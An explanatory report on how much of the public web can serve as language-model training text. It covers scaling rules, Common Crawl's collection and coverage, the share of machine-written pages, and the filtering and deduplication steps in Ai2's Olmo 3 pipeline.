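# How much of the public web is usable for training language models, and how much text is left

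## What it means for web text to be usable

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on an enormous collection of writing, most of it from the public web. There is no single figure for how much of the web is usable for training, because "usable" has at least four meanings and any percentage depends on what is counted and what total it is divided by.

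### Tokens, parameters and pretraining

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into *tokens*, which are usually pieces of words. A common word may be one token, and a rare one three or four. In large samples of English, one token corresponds to about 0.8 words, according to *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a widely used forecast of the supply of training text. The ratio varies. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), 16.2 billion words of training text became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 0.7 words per token.

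*Pretraining* is the first and largest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure compares this prediction with the actual next token to calculate the error, called the *loss*. It then adjusts the model's *parameters*, the numbers inside it, to make the loss slightly smaller. Later stages use far less text to turn the model into an assistant.

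An *epoch* is one full pass over the collection. A developer who runs four epochs over 5 trillion tokens has trained on 20 trillion tokens, but only 5 trillion of them were unique. People use "training tokens" for both numbers, which causes much confusion.

Computational work is measured in *FLOP*. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. The FLOP count here is a total rather than a speed, so it doesn't depend on how long a training run takes.

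### How much text a model needs

Two rules of thumb connect these quantities. The first gives the cost of a training run:

training compute (in FLOP) ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 comes from Kaplan and colleagues. To make a prediction, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition per token. Working out how each parameter should change takes about twice as many operations, which adds four more. The rule leaves out some smaller computations, such as those that grow with the length of the passage the model considers at once.

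The other rule is for splitting a fixed compute budget between model size and training text. The same compute can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls smoothly as parameters, data and compute grow, and they concluded that most extra compute should go into size. With ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large, trained on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, Gopher 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG 530 billion, and all three were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

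That advice turned out to be wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. In one of their three analyses they fixed nine compute budgets and, at each, trained models of different sizes on as many tokens as the budget allowed. Plotted against model size, the loss forms a valley. A model that is too small lacks capacity, and one that is too large runs out of budget before it has seen enough text. As the budgets grew, the bottom of the valley moved so that parameters and tokens rose at nearly equal rates. The team also fitted a formula to all the runs:

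loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is not fully predictable. The other two terms are the loss added by using a finite model and finite data. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to the earlier work by Kaplan and colleagues, which used the same learning-rate schedule (the plan for how large the parameter updates are over a run) for every run length. This made short runs look less effective than they could be.

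They then tested the prediction by training Chinchilla, which used the same compute as Gopher but had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became the standard rule for *compute-optimal* training, which splits a fixed amount of compute between parameters and tokens to get the best model.

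Take a model with 1 trillion parameters. It needs about 20 × 1 trillion = 20 trillion tokens, and training it costs about 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, or 1.2e26 in the usual shorthand. The table in Hoffmann and colleagues gives 21.2 trillion tokens and 1.27e26 FLOP for a model of this size. Such a run is no longer at the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post relaying figures from The New York Times, puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly an octillion calculations, or about 1e27. Because parameters and tokens grow together, the text requirement rises only with the square root of compute, so a hundred times the compute calls for ten times the text. At 1e27 FLOP the two rules give about 2.9 trillion parameters and 58 trillion tokens. (That is arithmetic, not a description of how OpenAI built Astra.)

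The example assumes a *dense* model, one that uses all its parameters for every token. Many large models today are instead *mixtures of experts*, which route each token through a small part of the network. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese family of such models, describes one with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any token, trained on 33 trillion tokens. Applying the compute rule to the active parameters gives about 9.7e24 FLOP; using all the parameters would give a figure more than thirty times too high. The 20-to-1 rule is harder to apply, because the model was trained on about 21 tokens per parameter counting all parameters, but about 670 counting only the active ones.

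The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is probably right to within a factor of two for a dense model, so the trillion-parameter example needs between 10 and 40 trillion tokens. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that Hoffmann's parameter counts were ambiguous by as much as 15.2%, reran the analysis under each reading, and still got about 20. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports 10 to 12 on two filtered web collections, and *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites a finding that better text lowers the best ratio. *Skaling* (2026) argues that the ratio falls as compute grows. Its preferred methods give 20 to 40 at 2e25 FLOP, while a Chinchilla-style formula fitted to the same runs gives about 380, though all of these figures extrapolate ten times beyond the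 data.

Developers often train far past the ratio on purpose, a practice called *overtraining*. Compute-optimal training minimises the compute used in training but ignores the compute needed to run the model afterwards, when a smaller model uses less for every query. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) adds that the case for overtraining gets stronger when users have a model attempt each problem many times. The figures below, collected by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), show how far past the ratio developers have gone.

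| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | about 1 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | about 1.7 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| LLaMA-1 7B | 7 billion | 1 trillion | about 143 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | about 286 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | about 1,875 |

Demand for text has grown because larger models need more of it and small models are now trained on much more than the rule prescribes. By 2025 Alibaba's Qwen3 had a training set of 36 trillion tokens, according to the model database of Epoch AI, a research institute. That is over a hundred times the 300 billion that was normal before Chinchilla.

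Forecasters care about the usable share of the web because a company can order more chips, contract for more power and raise more money, but the supply of text grows slowly. Epoch AI estimates that the compute behind frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which under the two rules calls for about 2.2 times as much text each year. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the indexed web holds, after adjustments, a few hundred trillion tokens of text, and that this stock grows by between 0% and 10% a year. If text runs out before chips, power or money do, developers who want to keep scaling would have to reuse text, generate it, turn to images, video or private records, or find methods that get more out of each token. With demand growing 2.2 times a year, doubling the usable share would delay the date when text runs out by only about ten months.

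### Four meanings of "usable"

Common Crawl, a non-profit, has collected web pages since 2007 and gives the copies away. Its archive now holds over 300 billion pages. Most open web datasets, including C4, RefinedWeb and RedPajama, are processed versions of that archive. Companies also run their own crawlers, but Common Crawl is the collection that outsiders can inspect, so most public figures for the usable share are based on it.

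A page in such an archive can be unusable because software extracts no readable text from it. Web pages arrive as code, and Villalobos and colleagues note that a page's total size is 10 to 20 times that of its plain text. Software has to separate the article from menus, scripts and layout instructions. It may find no article because the page is a photo gallery or a login screen, or it may miss an article that better software would recover.

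Other pages hold good text that the collection already has. A hundred websites may carry the same news agency story, and a crawler may fetch the same page every month for years. Whether a page is usable in this sense depends on what else has been collected, because only the first of several identical copies counts. Unlike the other losses, deleting the extra copies removes very little information.

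Developers mostly apply a more demanding standard, which is whether the text makes the model better. Villalobos and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard measure of quality, so they use a working definition in which one dataset is better than another of similar size if training on it gives better performance. Quality in this sense depends on what a page is compared with, so a page worth keeping for a developer short of text may not be worth keeping for one with plenty.

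The choice of text makes a large difference, at least in small experiments. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a published model recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models on combinations of the two. Better datasets accounted for a 12.0-fold gain in compute efficiency, so a model trained on the newest text needed about a twelfth of the compute to reach the same scores. Better model recipes accounted for a 3.7-fold gain. The runs used at most 1e19 FLOP, about one twelve-millionth of the compute in the trillion-parameter example, and the scores came from ten fairly easy benchmarks. The result is therefore good evidence that the choice of text matters, but much weaker evidence of how much it matters for frontier models.

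Finally, text is usable only if its use is permitted. Original, well-written text that would improve a model can still be off limits because its publisher blocks crawlers, its licence forbids the use or the law does. You can't tell from the writing alone whether it is permitted. Permission can also change after a page has been crawled, and Common Crawl keeps a list of publishers who have opted out.

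### The same 100 pages, counted differently

Published figures for the usable share differ widely, partly because researchers count different things. Suppose a crawler downloads 100 pages. Ten have no readable text, and the other 90 contain 100,000 tokens in total. Thirty of those 90 pages are copies, mostly short ones. A quality filter keeps 12 of the 60 distinct pages, and these tend to be long. The publishers of three of the 12 do not allow the pages to be used for training.

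| What is left | Pages | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the crawler downloaded | 100 | no text extracted yet |
| Pages with readable text | 90 | 100,000 |
| The same, without copies | 60 | 80,000 |
| Pages good enough to help a model | 12 | 40,000 |
| Pages whose publishers allow the use | 9 | 30,000 |

The share that survives the quality filter depends on whether we count pages or tokens, and whether the total includes copies. The 12 pages that pass make up 12% of all pages, or 20% of the pages left after removing copies. They contain 40% of the tokens in all the extracted text, or 50% of the tokens in the text without copies. Adding the permission test lowers these shares to 9%, 15%, 30% and 37.5%, respectively.

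The share of tokens kept is higher here than the share of pages kept because the filter favours long pages. A filter that kept mostly short pages would reverse the order, so no fixed factor converts between the two. Readers can hardly interpret a percentage without knowing whether it counts pages or tokens and what text the filtering started from.

The usable share of web text depends on whether it is measured before or after filtering. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text can be used for training without much harm to performance. One of the experiments behind that range, by Marion and colleagues in 2023, began with Common Crawl text that ordinary processing had already cut to 20% of its original size. The best model was trained on half of what remained, so the usable share was 50% of the processed text, or 10% of the original.

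## What Common Crawl collects and what it misses

Any Common Crawl-based estimate of how much of the web is usable leaves out everything the crawler never fetched. It also reflects the archive's mix of languages and, since 2022, a growing amount of text written by language models.

### One crawl, step by step

A crawl starts from a list of addresses. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, describe how Common Crawl, where all three work, draws it up. The organisation keeps a database of known addresses and builds each month's list from the previous version. To set priorities it ranks sites by *harmonic centrality*, which measures how easily someone following links would arrive at a site:

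centrality of site x = sum, over every other site y, of 1 / (number of links on the shortest path from y to x)

A site that a million others link to directly gets a million points from them, or 250,000 if the shortest path from each is four links long. Staff also limit how many pages the crawler takes from each *host* (a named server, such as blog.example.org).

The crawler then requests each address, unless the site's owner has told it not to, and stores the server's response. Links on the fetched pages supply addresses for later crawls.

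The latest crawl ran from 6 to 19 November. According to Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), it captured 2.20 billion pages from 41.2 million hosts. Uncompressed, the pages take up 382.14 TiB (about 420 terabytes), or about 190 kilobytes a page. Common Crawl publishes the data in three main formats.

| Format | What it holds | Compressed size, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
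| WARC | The server's full response, including the page's code | 87.78 TiB |
| WAT | Metadata about the response, such as its headers and links | 14.26 TiB |
| WET | Plain text extracted from the page | 6.03 TiB |

Very little of the crawl's volume is text. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, put a typical month's WET files at about 20 terabytes once decompressed. That is about 5% of November's 420 terabytes, and the rest is mostly markup and scripts. Even the 5% overstates the amount of article text, because WET files also keep menus and cookie notices.

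In November, 767.9 million pages, or 35% of the crawl, had addresses that Common Crawl had never visited before. The share in October was 38% (830.1 million of 2.16 billion), according to Common Crawl's *October 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). Nearly all the other pages were repeat visits, because Common Crawl treats each monthly crawl as a separate sample of the web and deliberately returns often to popular pages. November's crawl is less than 1% of the whole archive, which has over 300 billion captures but, because of the repeat visits, far fewer different pages. Two addresses often lead to the same page, so a new address doesn't guarantee new text, and an old address may have a new article on it.

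Many captures contain little text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 112.7 billion of the 194.9 billion captures made between January 2019 and August 2026, or 58%, have at least 500 characters of main text, about 80 English words. The share stayed between 54.7% and 63.1% across all 71 crawls, so this minimum length excludes roughly two in five captures before any quality filtering.

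### How much of the web the crawler reaches

Nobody has a complete list of web pages to check a crawl against. Researchers can still estimate coverage from the overlap between crawls, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by tagging some and seeing how many they catch again. Paris and Paris (2026), in *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections*, picture the web as an urn of addresses. In each round the crawler draws a fraction c of the urn. A fraction α of the addresses then survives to the next round, and new ones replace the rest. The share of one crawl's addresses that turn up again t rounds later should be:

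overlap = c × α^t

The overlap falls along a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic scale. The survival rate and the coverage can be read from the line's slope and starting height, respectively. Paris and Paris applied this method to the German Academic Web, an archive of 15 half-yearly crawls that started from German university homepages, and found that each crawl covered about 46% of the addresses it could have reached.

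Paris and colleagues then applied the model to 51 Common Crawl snapshots from 2020 to 2025, counting domains (such as example.org) instead of single addresses. The simple urn failed. They fitted it once to the overlaps and once to the number of different domains that pile up over successive crawls, and the two fits disagreed about both c and α. So they added a permanent core, a fraction κ of the urn that never disappears and that the crawler always visits:

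overlap = κ + (1 − κ) × c × α^t

With this change, both fits gave a core of about 0.4, meaning that about 40% of the domains in the urn appear in every crawl, while the rest appear in only some. The fitted coverage was about 0.78.

A domain counts as covered if the crawl includes just one of its pages. The urn also contains only domains that the crawler's rules allow, so sites the crawler has never discovered can't lower the score. The study has figures for single addresses only from the German Academic Web, where the core made up 6% of reachable addresses and each crawl drew 51% of the rest, so it captured a little over half of the total, not far from the earlier 46%. Only 62% of addresses outside the core survived each half-year, so a page that one crawl misses may well be gone by the next.

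There is more direct evidence on how deeply the crawler goes into each site. Common Crawl records how many addresses it knows on each host and how many it fetched. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026) combines these records for a crawl from early 2024 with labels from GneissWeb, an IBM quality filter, that mark which fetched pages were good enough for training. Across 5.65 million hosts, the correlation between how completely the crawler covered a host and how many of its pages passed the filter was −0.08, which is close to zero. The ranking by centrality evidently doesn't steer the crawler towards text that passes the filter. The ranking wasn't meant to do this, since Common Crawl set out to make a broad sample of the web for all kinds of users.

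Ostendorff multiplied each host's unfetched addresses by the share of good pages among its fetched ones and estimated that this one crawl missed 58 million good pages. About 62% of them were on just 6.5% of hosts, and news publishers and scholarly repositories were prominent among the sites the crawl covered poorly. At 1,000 tokens a page, that is 58 billion tokens, a small amount for a developer who needs tens of trillions. Ostendorff's extrapolation to the hundred or so crawls in the archive gives about 6 trillion, but it counts a page again each time a crawl misses it, so the real total could be much lower. Both estimates also assume that unfetched pages are as good as fetched ones from the same host.

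A crawler built for training data would probably collect good text more efficiently than Common Crawl. In a simulation on pages that Common Crawl had already fetched, Ostendorff scored three sample pages per host, then fetched more pages from the hosts with the best samples. With a small budget, this collected up to 7.8 times as many good pages per fetch as taking the same number of pages from every host, but the advantage fell to 1.7 times as the budget grew. Three pages are a useful sample because about half of the variation in quality scores is between hosts. Fetching the most pages from the most central hosts barely beat treating all hosts equally. Ostendorff hasn't tried the method in a live crawl, where the crawler would also have to discover new addresses and avoid overloading servers. Still, a company that aims its own crawler at good text can expect to keep a larger share of what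 it fetches than the open datasets suggest.

### Pages that arrive empty or cut short

Common Crawl does not archive anything behind a login or inside an app. Visokay and colleagues point out that this excludes many of the largest social media platforms, even where the posts are publicly visible.

Other pages get into the archive without their text because the crawler saves the server's response but doesn't run the scripts in it. Many sites send a nearly empty page and use scripts to load the article in the reader's browser, so the archive holds only the nearly empty page. Some of the 42% of captures with too little text are probably of this kind, though the figure doesn't separate them from photo galleries and login screens.

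Common Crawl's crawler stops reading a file when it reaches a size limit, so large files are saved incomplete. It has a limit because some addresses, such as radio streams, never stop sending data. Common Crawl notes that the limit was 1 MiB until March 2025 and is now 5 MiB. The average web page is far smaller than that, but PDFs are often larger. A cut-off PDF is also harder to recover than a cut-off web page, because the index a program needs to read a PDF is normally at the end of the file.

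For its FinePDFs project (2025), Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, gathered the PDFs in Common Crawl's snapshots, downloaded truncated files again from their original addresses and used character recognition on scans. This produced about 3 trillion tokens from 475 million documents, equivalent to about a twelfth of the training set of Alibaba's Qwen3. Most earlier web datasets had skipped PDFs, so much of this text was new to open training sets.

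### Languages, and the shortage of Chinese

Zhang and colleagues counted English as the main language of 45.14% of the pages in a snapshot, and Chinese as the main language of 5.19%. Visokay and colleagues estimated that, among pages with enough text in August 2026, 35.9% were only in English, 25.0% were in English and another language, and 37.3% contained no English.

The English text in one monthly snapshot is about 9 terabytes. At six bytes a word (counting the space) and 0.8 words a token, that is a little under 2 trillion tokens before cleaning, and much of it repeats earlier months. Builders of large English datasets therefore have to pool dozens of snapshots.

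Common Crawl collects only about 1 terabyte of Chinese text a month, and much of it is spam. Zhang and colleagues sampled 1% of the Chinese text in each February's crawl from 2021 to 2026. They trained a tokenizer on the sample, so that frequent phrases became single tokens, and looked up each token with a search engine. A language model then sorted the tokens into normal content and five kinds of pollution, including pornography and gambling. In 2026, 79.52% of the tokens were polluted, and pornography alone made up 68.72%. In earlier years, the polluted share ranged from 34.83% in 2024 to 62.90% in 2023.

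The polluted share of all Chinese web text is probably lower than four fifths, because the percentages cover only tokens of three or more Chinese characters. A tokenizer builds such long tokens from phrases that recur word for word, and spam pages repeat themselves more than ordinary writing does. The audit used one crawl per year, so part of the jump from 38.01% in 2025 may reflect which sites the crawler happened to visit. Cleaning evidently works, since five of the 11 open Chinese datasets it examined contained less than 1% polluted tokens, though the Chinese part of OSCAR, a broad multilingual collection, contained 83.38%.

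*China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese experts increasingly warn that a lack of good Chinese text could hold back the country's AI developers as much as US export controls on chips. Stan cites a W3Techs estimate that Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content, though W3Techs counts websites, not pages. Closed platforms matter at least as much as the size of the open web, because WeChat and Douyin don't share their data with outside developers. DeepSeek found 33 trillion tokens for V4, so Chinese developers are short of accessible text in their own language rather than text in general. In June 2026 China's National Data Administration announced a plan to build checked training datasets by 2028 for fields such as manufacturing, energy and health care.

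### How much of the text machines wrote

Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, language models have written a growing share of new web pages. These pages don't add to the supply of human writing, whether or not training on them harms a model.

Several groups have tried to measure how much web text is written by AI. Visokay and colleagues ran detection software on 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* covers 10,000 English pages from each of 49 snapshots. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing agency Graphite, covers 55,400 dated English articles selected from Common Crawl. According to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*, researchers at Imperial College London, Stanford and the Internet Archive instead sampled English-language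 sites from the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine.

| Source | What it counts | Date | Machine-written share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | All English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in any language with at least 500 characters | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | The same, English-only pages | August 2026 | 33% |
| Pew Research Center | Dated English pages published since ChatGPT | July 2026 | 35% |
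| The Decoder | New English-language websites | mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles | early 2026 | 50% |

All but Graphite's figure include human writing that a model edited. Graphite counts articles that are mostly machine-written.

All these results depend at least partly on Pangram, a family of AI-text detectors. Its free version, Open Pangram, is a small language model that its developers trained further on labelled examples of human, AI-edited and AI-generated text. For pages containing English, Visokay and colleagues added a second detector, Binoculars, which needs no labelled examples. It measures how surprising a text is to one language model, then divides this by how surprising a second model's predictions for the same text are to the first model. AI-generated text tends to score low because models are more likely to generate predictable words.

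Detectors accuse some human writers and miss some machine text. If a detector flags a share f of all pages, wrongly flags a share p of human pages and catches a share s of machine pages, the true share is:

true share = (f − p) / (s − p)

To find p, Visokay and colleagues ran Open Pangram on crawls from before 2022, when models had written almost nothing on the web, so nearly every flag was a mistake. It flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. To find s, they ran it on known machine text, and it caught 72.5% of the text in English and 36.3% in other languages. If it flags 20% of English-only pages, the true share of machine-written pages is (20 − 4.5) / (72.5 − 4.5), or about 23%. Their actual estimates use a more elaborate statistical model that lets the error rates vary with the kind of page.

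The model's range for machine text across all languages, 22.9% to 24.4%, is too narrow. Outside English, the detector catches only 36.3% of machine text, so the estimate counts each page it catches as almost three. The test collection used to measure that rate has no French, Spanish or Japanese. The Binoculars detector did little better than chance on real web pages, so even the English estimate depends mostly on Open Pangram.

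Much of the spread in the table arises because some estimates cover only new pages and others cover all pages. Most of the web is older than ChatGPT, so a large share of new text is still a modest share of the total. Using the same crawl, Pew Research Center reports 10% for all pages and 35% for new ones, though the second figure covers only the 10% to 15% of pages that carry a publication date.

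The gap between Pew's 10% and the 33% for English-only pages is harder to explain, because both teams ran Open Pangram on Common Crawl pages, only a month apart. Pew didn't correct its count. In its samples, the detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. With that as p and 72.5% as s, the formula raises the 10% to about 13%. Pew also mentions no minimum length. If 42% of its pages had too little text to trigger the detector, the share among the longer pages would be about 22%, still 11 points short. Much of the remainder is probably due to the cutoff, the Open Pangram score that researchers choose as the minimum for flagging a page. Visokay and colleagues flagged 4.5% of old English-only pages, against Pew's 1%, which suggests that they used a looser cutoff, and a looser cutoff catches more lightly edited text. Pew also ran the detector on WET text, including menus, while Visokay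 and colleagues extracted the main text first. For now, one can say only that models wrote or edited between a tenth and a third of English pages.

Graphite's 50% applies to a narrower group, articles and list-style posts of at least 100 words. Its three detectors wrongly flagged between 1.4% and 1.8% of articles from before ChatGPT and missed, on average, under 2% of machine-written ones. But the machine-written test articles were unedited output from three models, so the detectors probably miss more on the real web. The 2025 version used one detector, with a false-positive rate of 4.2% (Axios, *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet*, 2025), and its estimates were about 3 percentage points higher.

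The trends also appear to conflict. Graphite finds that the machine-written share of new articles has stayed near half since early 2025. Visokay and colleagues find that the machine-written share of all pages has grown faster since then, by 8.1 percentage points a year compared with 4.6 in the two years before. If a steady half of all new pages were machine-written, the overall share would still rise, but more and more slowly. The most likely explanation is that other kinds of page are catching up with articles. About 79% of the increase since 2021 came from the least-linked sites, which are mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal pages. The machine-written share reached 27.5% of pages on these sites, compared with 11.6% on the best-linked sites and about 6% on .edu and .gov domains.

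The share of new pages written by models matters more for the supply of human text than their share of the whole web. If models write a third to a half of what people now publish in English, the stock of human writing grows only half to two thirds as fast as it would if people wrote every new page.

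## From raw crawl to training set: extraction, filtering and deduplication

To turn a crawl into training text, developers extract the text from each page's code, delete unsuitable pages and remove copies. Few publish how much they remove. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute, does so for Olmo 3, a family of language models whose training data and processing code it gives away. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) started from 104 Common Crawl snapshots covering mid-2013 to the end of 2024 and counted the documents left after each step. A document here is the text of one capture, so a page the crawler fetched ten times starts out as ten documents.

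| Step | Documents left | Kept at this step | Kept since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting text from the crawl | 252.6 billion | | 100% |
| Heuristic and English filters | 38.8 billion | 15.4% | 15.4% |
| Removing exact copies | 12.8 billion | 33% | 5.1% |
| Removing near copies | 9.8 billion | 77% | 3.9% |
| Removing repeated passages | 9.7 billion | 99% | 3.8% |
| Choosing the final mix | 3.15 billion | 32% | 1.2% |

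The 9.7 billion documents form a pool of 8.14 trillion tokens, from which Ai2 picks the web text it trains on.

### Extracting the text

An extractor turns a page's code into a tree of nested elements, such as headings, paragraphs, menus and footers, and then has to identify which branches hold the article. *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) describes an extractor built for its own pipeline that scores each region of a page on its amount of text per element, the share of that text inside links and its depth in the tree. Menus score low because nearly all their text is links.

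Developers can skip this work by using Common Crawl's ready-made WET text, but they get worse models. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) compared three versions of the text from the same crawl. They applied the same filters to each version and trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on the result. They then scored the models on 22 tasks, where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. The model trained on WET text scored 20.7, while those trained on text from two dedicated extractors, Resiliparse and Trafilatura, scored 24.1 and 24.5. Li and colleagues chose Resiliparse because it runs eight times faster than Trafilatura, and Ai2 followed their choice.

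The two extractors produce very different amounts of text. From 10,000 archive files of the December 2025 snapshot, Gowtham and colleagues got 54.6 billion English tokens with Resiliparse and 35.5 billion with Trafilatura. Part of the difference was clutter, since small models trained on equal amounts of each text averaged 43.3% on nine benchmarks with Trafilatura and 40.9% with Resiliparse. But a test with equal amounts measures only how clean the text is, not how many good paragraphs Trafilatura dropped, which matters to a developer who is short of text.

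Mathematics is the clearest case of good text lost in extraction. Pages often display formulas through special markup or scripts, which general extractors drop or garble. According to *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* (2025), Essential AI's paper on its dataset of that name, the builders of the FineMath collection trained a classifier to find mathematical pages, extracted billions of pages again with software designed for mathematics, and then filtered the result with a second classifier. Ai2 uses 34.1 billion tokens of FineMath as a separate source because FineMath preserves the notation. Essential AI also labels every document in its own dataset for extraction errors and missing content.

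### Filtering by fixed rules

Ai2 next removed about 217 billion documents, nearly all by fixed rules. The appendix to *Olmo 3* breaks this total down by filter, in the order Ai2 ran them.

| Filter | Documents removed | Share of the start |
|---|---|---|
| Address blocklists | 2.3 billion | 0.9% |
| Length | 103.4 billion | 40.4% |
| Symbols | 56.5 billion | 22.1% |
| Internal repetition | 32.1 billion | 12.5% |
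| Line clean-up | 7.1 billion | 2.8% |
| English only | 6.2 billion | 2.4% |
| Suspicious sentences | 9.3 billion | 3.7% |

*Blocklists* contain the addresses of known spam and adult sites, along with words that make an address suspect. Gowtham and colleagues, who use similar rules and publish their exact settings, sort these words by severity. Some disqualify a page wherever they occur in the address, some only when they occur as separate words, and the mildest only when two occur together.

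The *length* filter drops very short and very long pages. FLUX sets the limits at 50 and 100,000 words. Ai2 lost 40% of documents at this step, which is close to the 42% of captures that Visokay and colleagues estimate have under 500 characters of main text. Most of the pages Ai2 dropped therefore probably had hardly any writing to judge.

*Symbol* rules are meant to remove pages that aren't prose. FLUX rejects a page if its average word is shorter than 3 or longer than 10 characters, if fewer than 80% of its words contain a letter, or if it has more than one symbol for every ten words. It also requires at least two very common English words, such as "the" and "with".

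*Repetition* rules check how much of a page is repeated text. FLUX rejects a page if more than 30% of its lines are duplicates, or if one two-word phrase accounts for over 20% of its characters. The limits tighten as phrases get longer, so repeated ten-word sequences can make up no more than 10% of the characters. These rules are meant to catch keyword spam, but they can also catch song lyrics and poems with refrains.

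Line clean-up deletes lines such as "items in cart" or "read more", then drops any document left empty. The last filter, which Ai2 borrowed from the multilingual dataset MADLAD-400, removes documents that have fewer than five sentences or in which at least a fifth of the sentences look suspicious, for example because they contain many capitalised words.

For *language identification*, both pipelines use a small classifier that estimates how likely a text is to be in each of 176 languages. They keep a page if its English score is at least 0.65. The classifier scores the whole page, so pages in mixed languages can pass. In one example from Gowtham and colleagues, a page with 400 bytes of English and 600 bytes of French scores 0.70 and passes. Scoring each line separately and averaging by length would give 0.38. Gowtham and colleagues kept whole-page scoring because it retained 3.1 billion more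 tokens in their sample and trained a slightly better model.

Ai2 spent about $11,300 on rented computers for the filtering step, or one dollar for every 22 million documents. The repetition rules took 31% of the running time and the blocklists under 2%, which is why pipelines usually run the faster filters first.

The filter-by-filter figures don't quite match the totals. They add up to 216.9 billion removed documents, which would leave 35.7 billion of the original 252.6 billion, but the appendix reports 38.7 billion. The 252.6 billion is probably about 1% too low. If 103.4 billion documents were 40.42% of the starting total, that total was about 256 billion, which fits the other figures. In that case, the filters kept 15.1% of documents, as the appendix reports, rather than 15.4%.

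The main text and the appendix also differ by 0.1 billion on how many documents remained after filtering and the removal of exact copies. Ettinger and colleagues describe running Resiliparse on full WARC files in the main text, but on WET files in the appendix. The main text is almost certainly right, because WET files contain no HTML from which to extract text.

### Why the order of the filters matters

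The English filter appears to have removed only 2.4% of documents, although more than half of Common Crawl is in other languages. Ai2 ran it after five other filters, which had probably already deleted most of the non-English pages. Rules written for English unintentionally remove pages in other languages. For instance, Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so a program that counts words by spaces finds very few on a Chinese page and rejects it as too short.

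Gowtham and colleagues ran language identification much earlier, directly after the blocklists. They counted documents and tokens at each step for 10,000 archive files of the March 2025 snapshot. (The document percentages below take the sum of the rows, 235.4 million, as the start.)

| FLUX filter, in order | Documents removed | Tokens removed |
|---|---|---|
| Address blocklists | 0.02 million (under 0.1%) | under 0.1 billion (under 0.1%) |
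| Language identification | 156.4 million (66%) | 344.0 billion (81%) |
| Length and symbol rules | 12.8 million (5%) | 6.2 billion (1.5%) |
| Repetition rules | 14.9 million (6%) | 19.4 billion (4.6%) |
| Rules on common words and unclosed brackets | 6.8 million (3%) | 3.8 billion (0.9%) |
| Line clean-up, and pages it cut by over 5% | 6.5 million (3%) | 4.3 billion (1.0%) |
| Left before removing copies | 37.9 million (16%) | 37.6 billion (8.8%) |

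Language alone accounts for two thirds of the documents. Its share of the tokens is even larger, partly because Gowtham and colleagues counted with the tokenizer of GPT-2, an early English model, which splits most other languages into many more pieces. The remaining rules kept 48% of the English documents. The token column also has about 9 billion tokens missing from its rows, only 2% of the starting total.

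The length rules affect documents and tokens very differently. Nine million of the deleted pages had too few words, and together they held only 0.47 billion tokens. Another 5,969 documents were too long and held 1.77 billion tokens. Ai2's length filter removed 40% of the documents, but it may therefore have removed only a small part of the text.

Rules that reject whole pages also lose good text. C4, a 2019 dataset, popularised the practice of rejecting any page that contains a word from a list of bad words. Gowtham and colleagues compared a pipeline that used this list and other page-level rules with their final version, which drops the list and cuts bad lines out of pages instead. After deduplication, the final version had 27.2 billion tokens, up from 23.4 billion, and the average score of a model trained on the text rose from 44.2% to 45.5%. The models had only 530 million parameters,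 each result comes from a single run, and the team was testing its own pipeline. Still, the increase in both text and score suggests that the stricter rules had been discarding useful pages.

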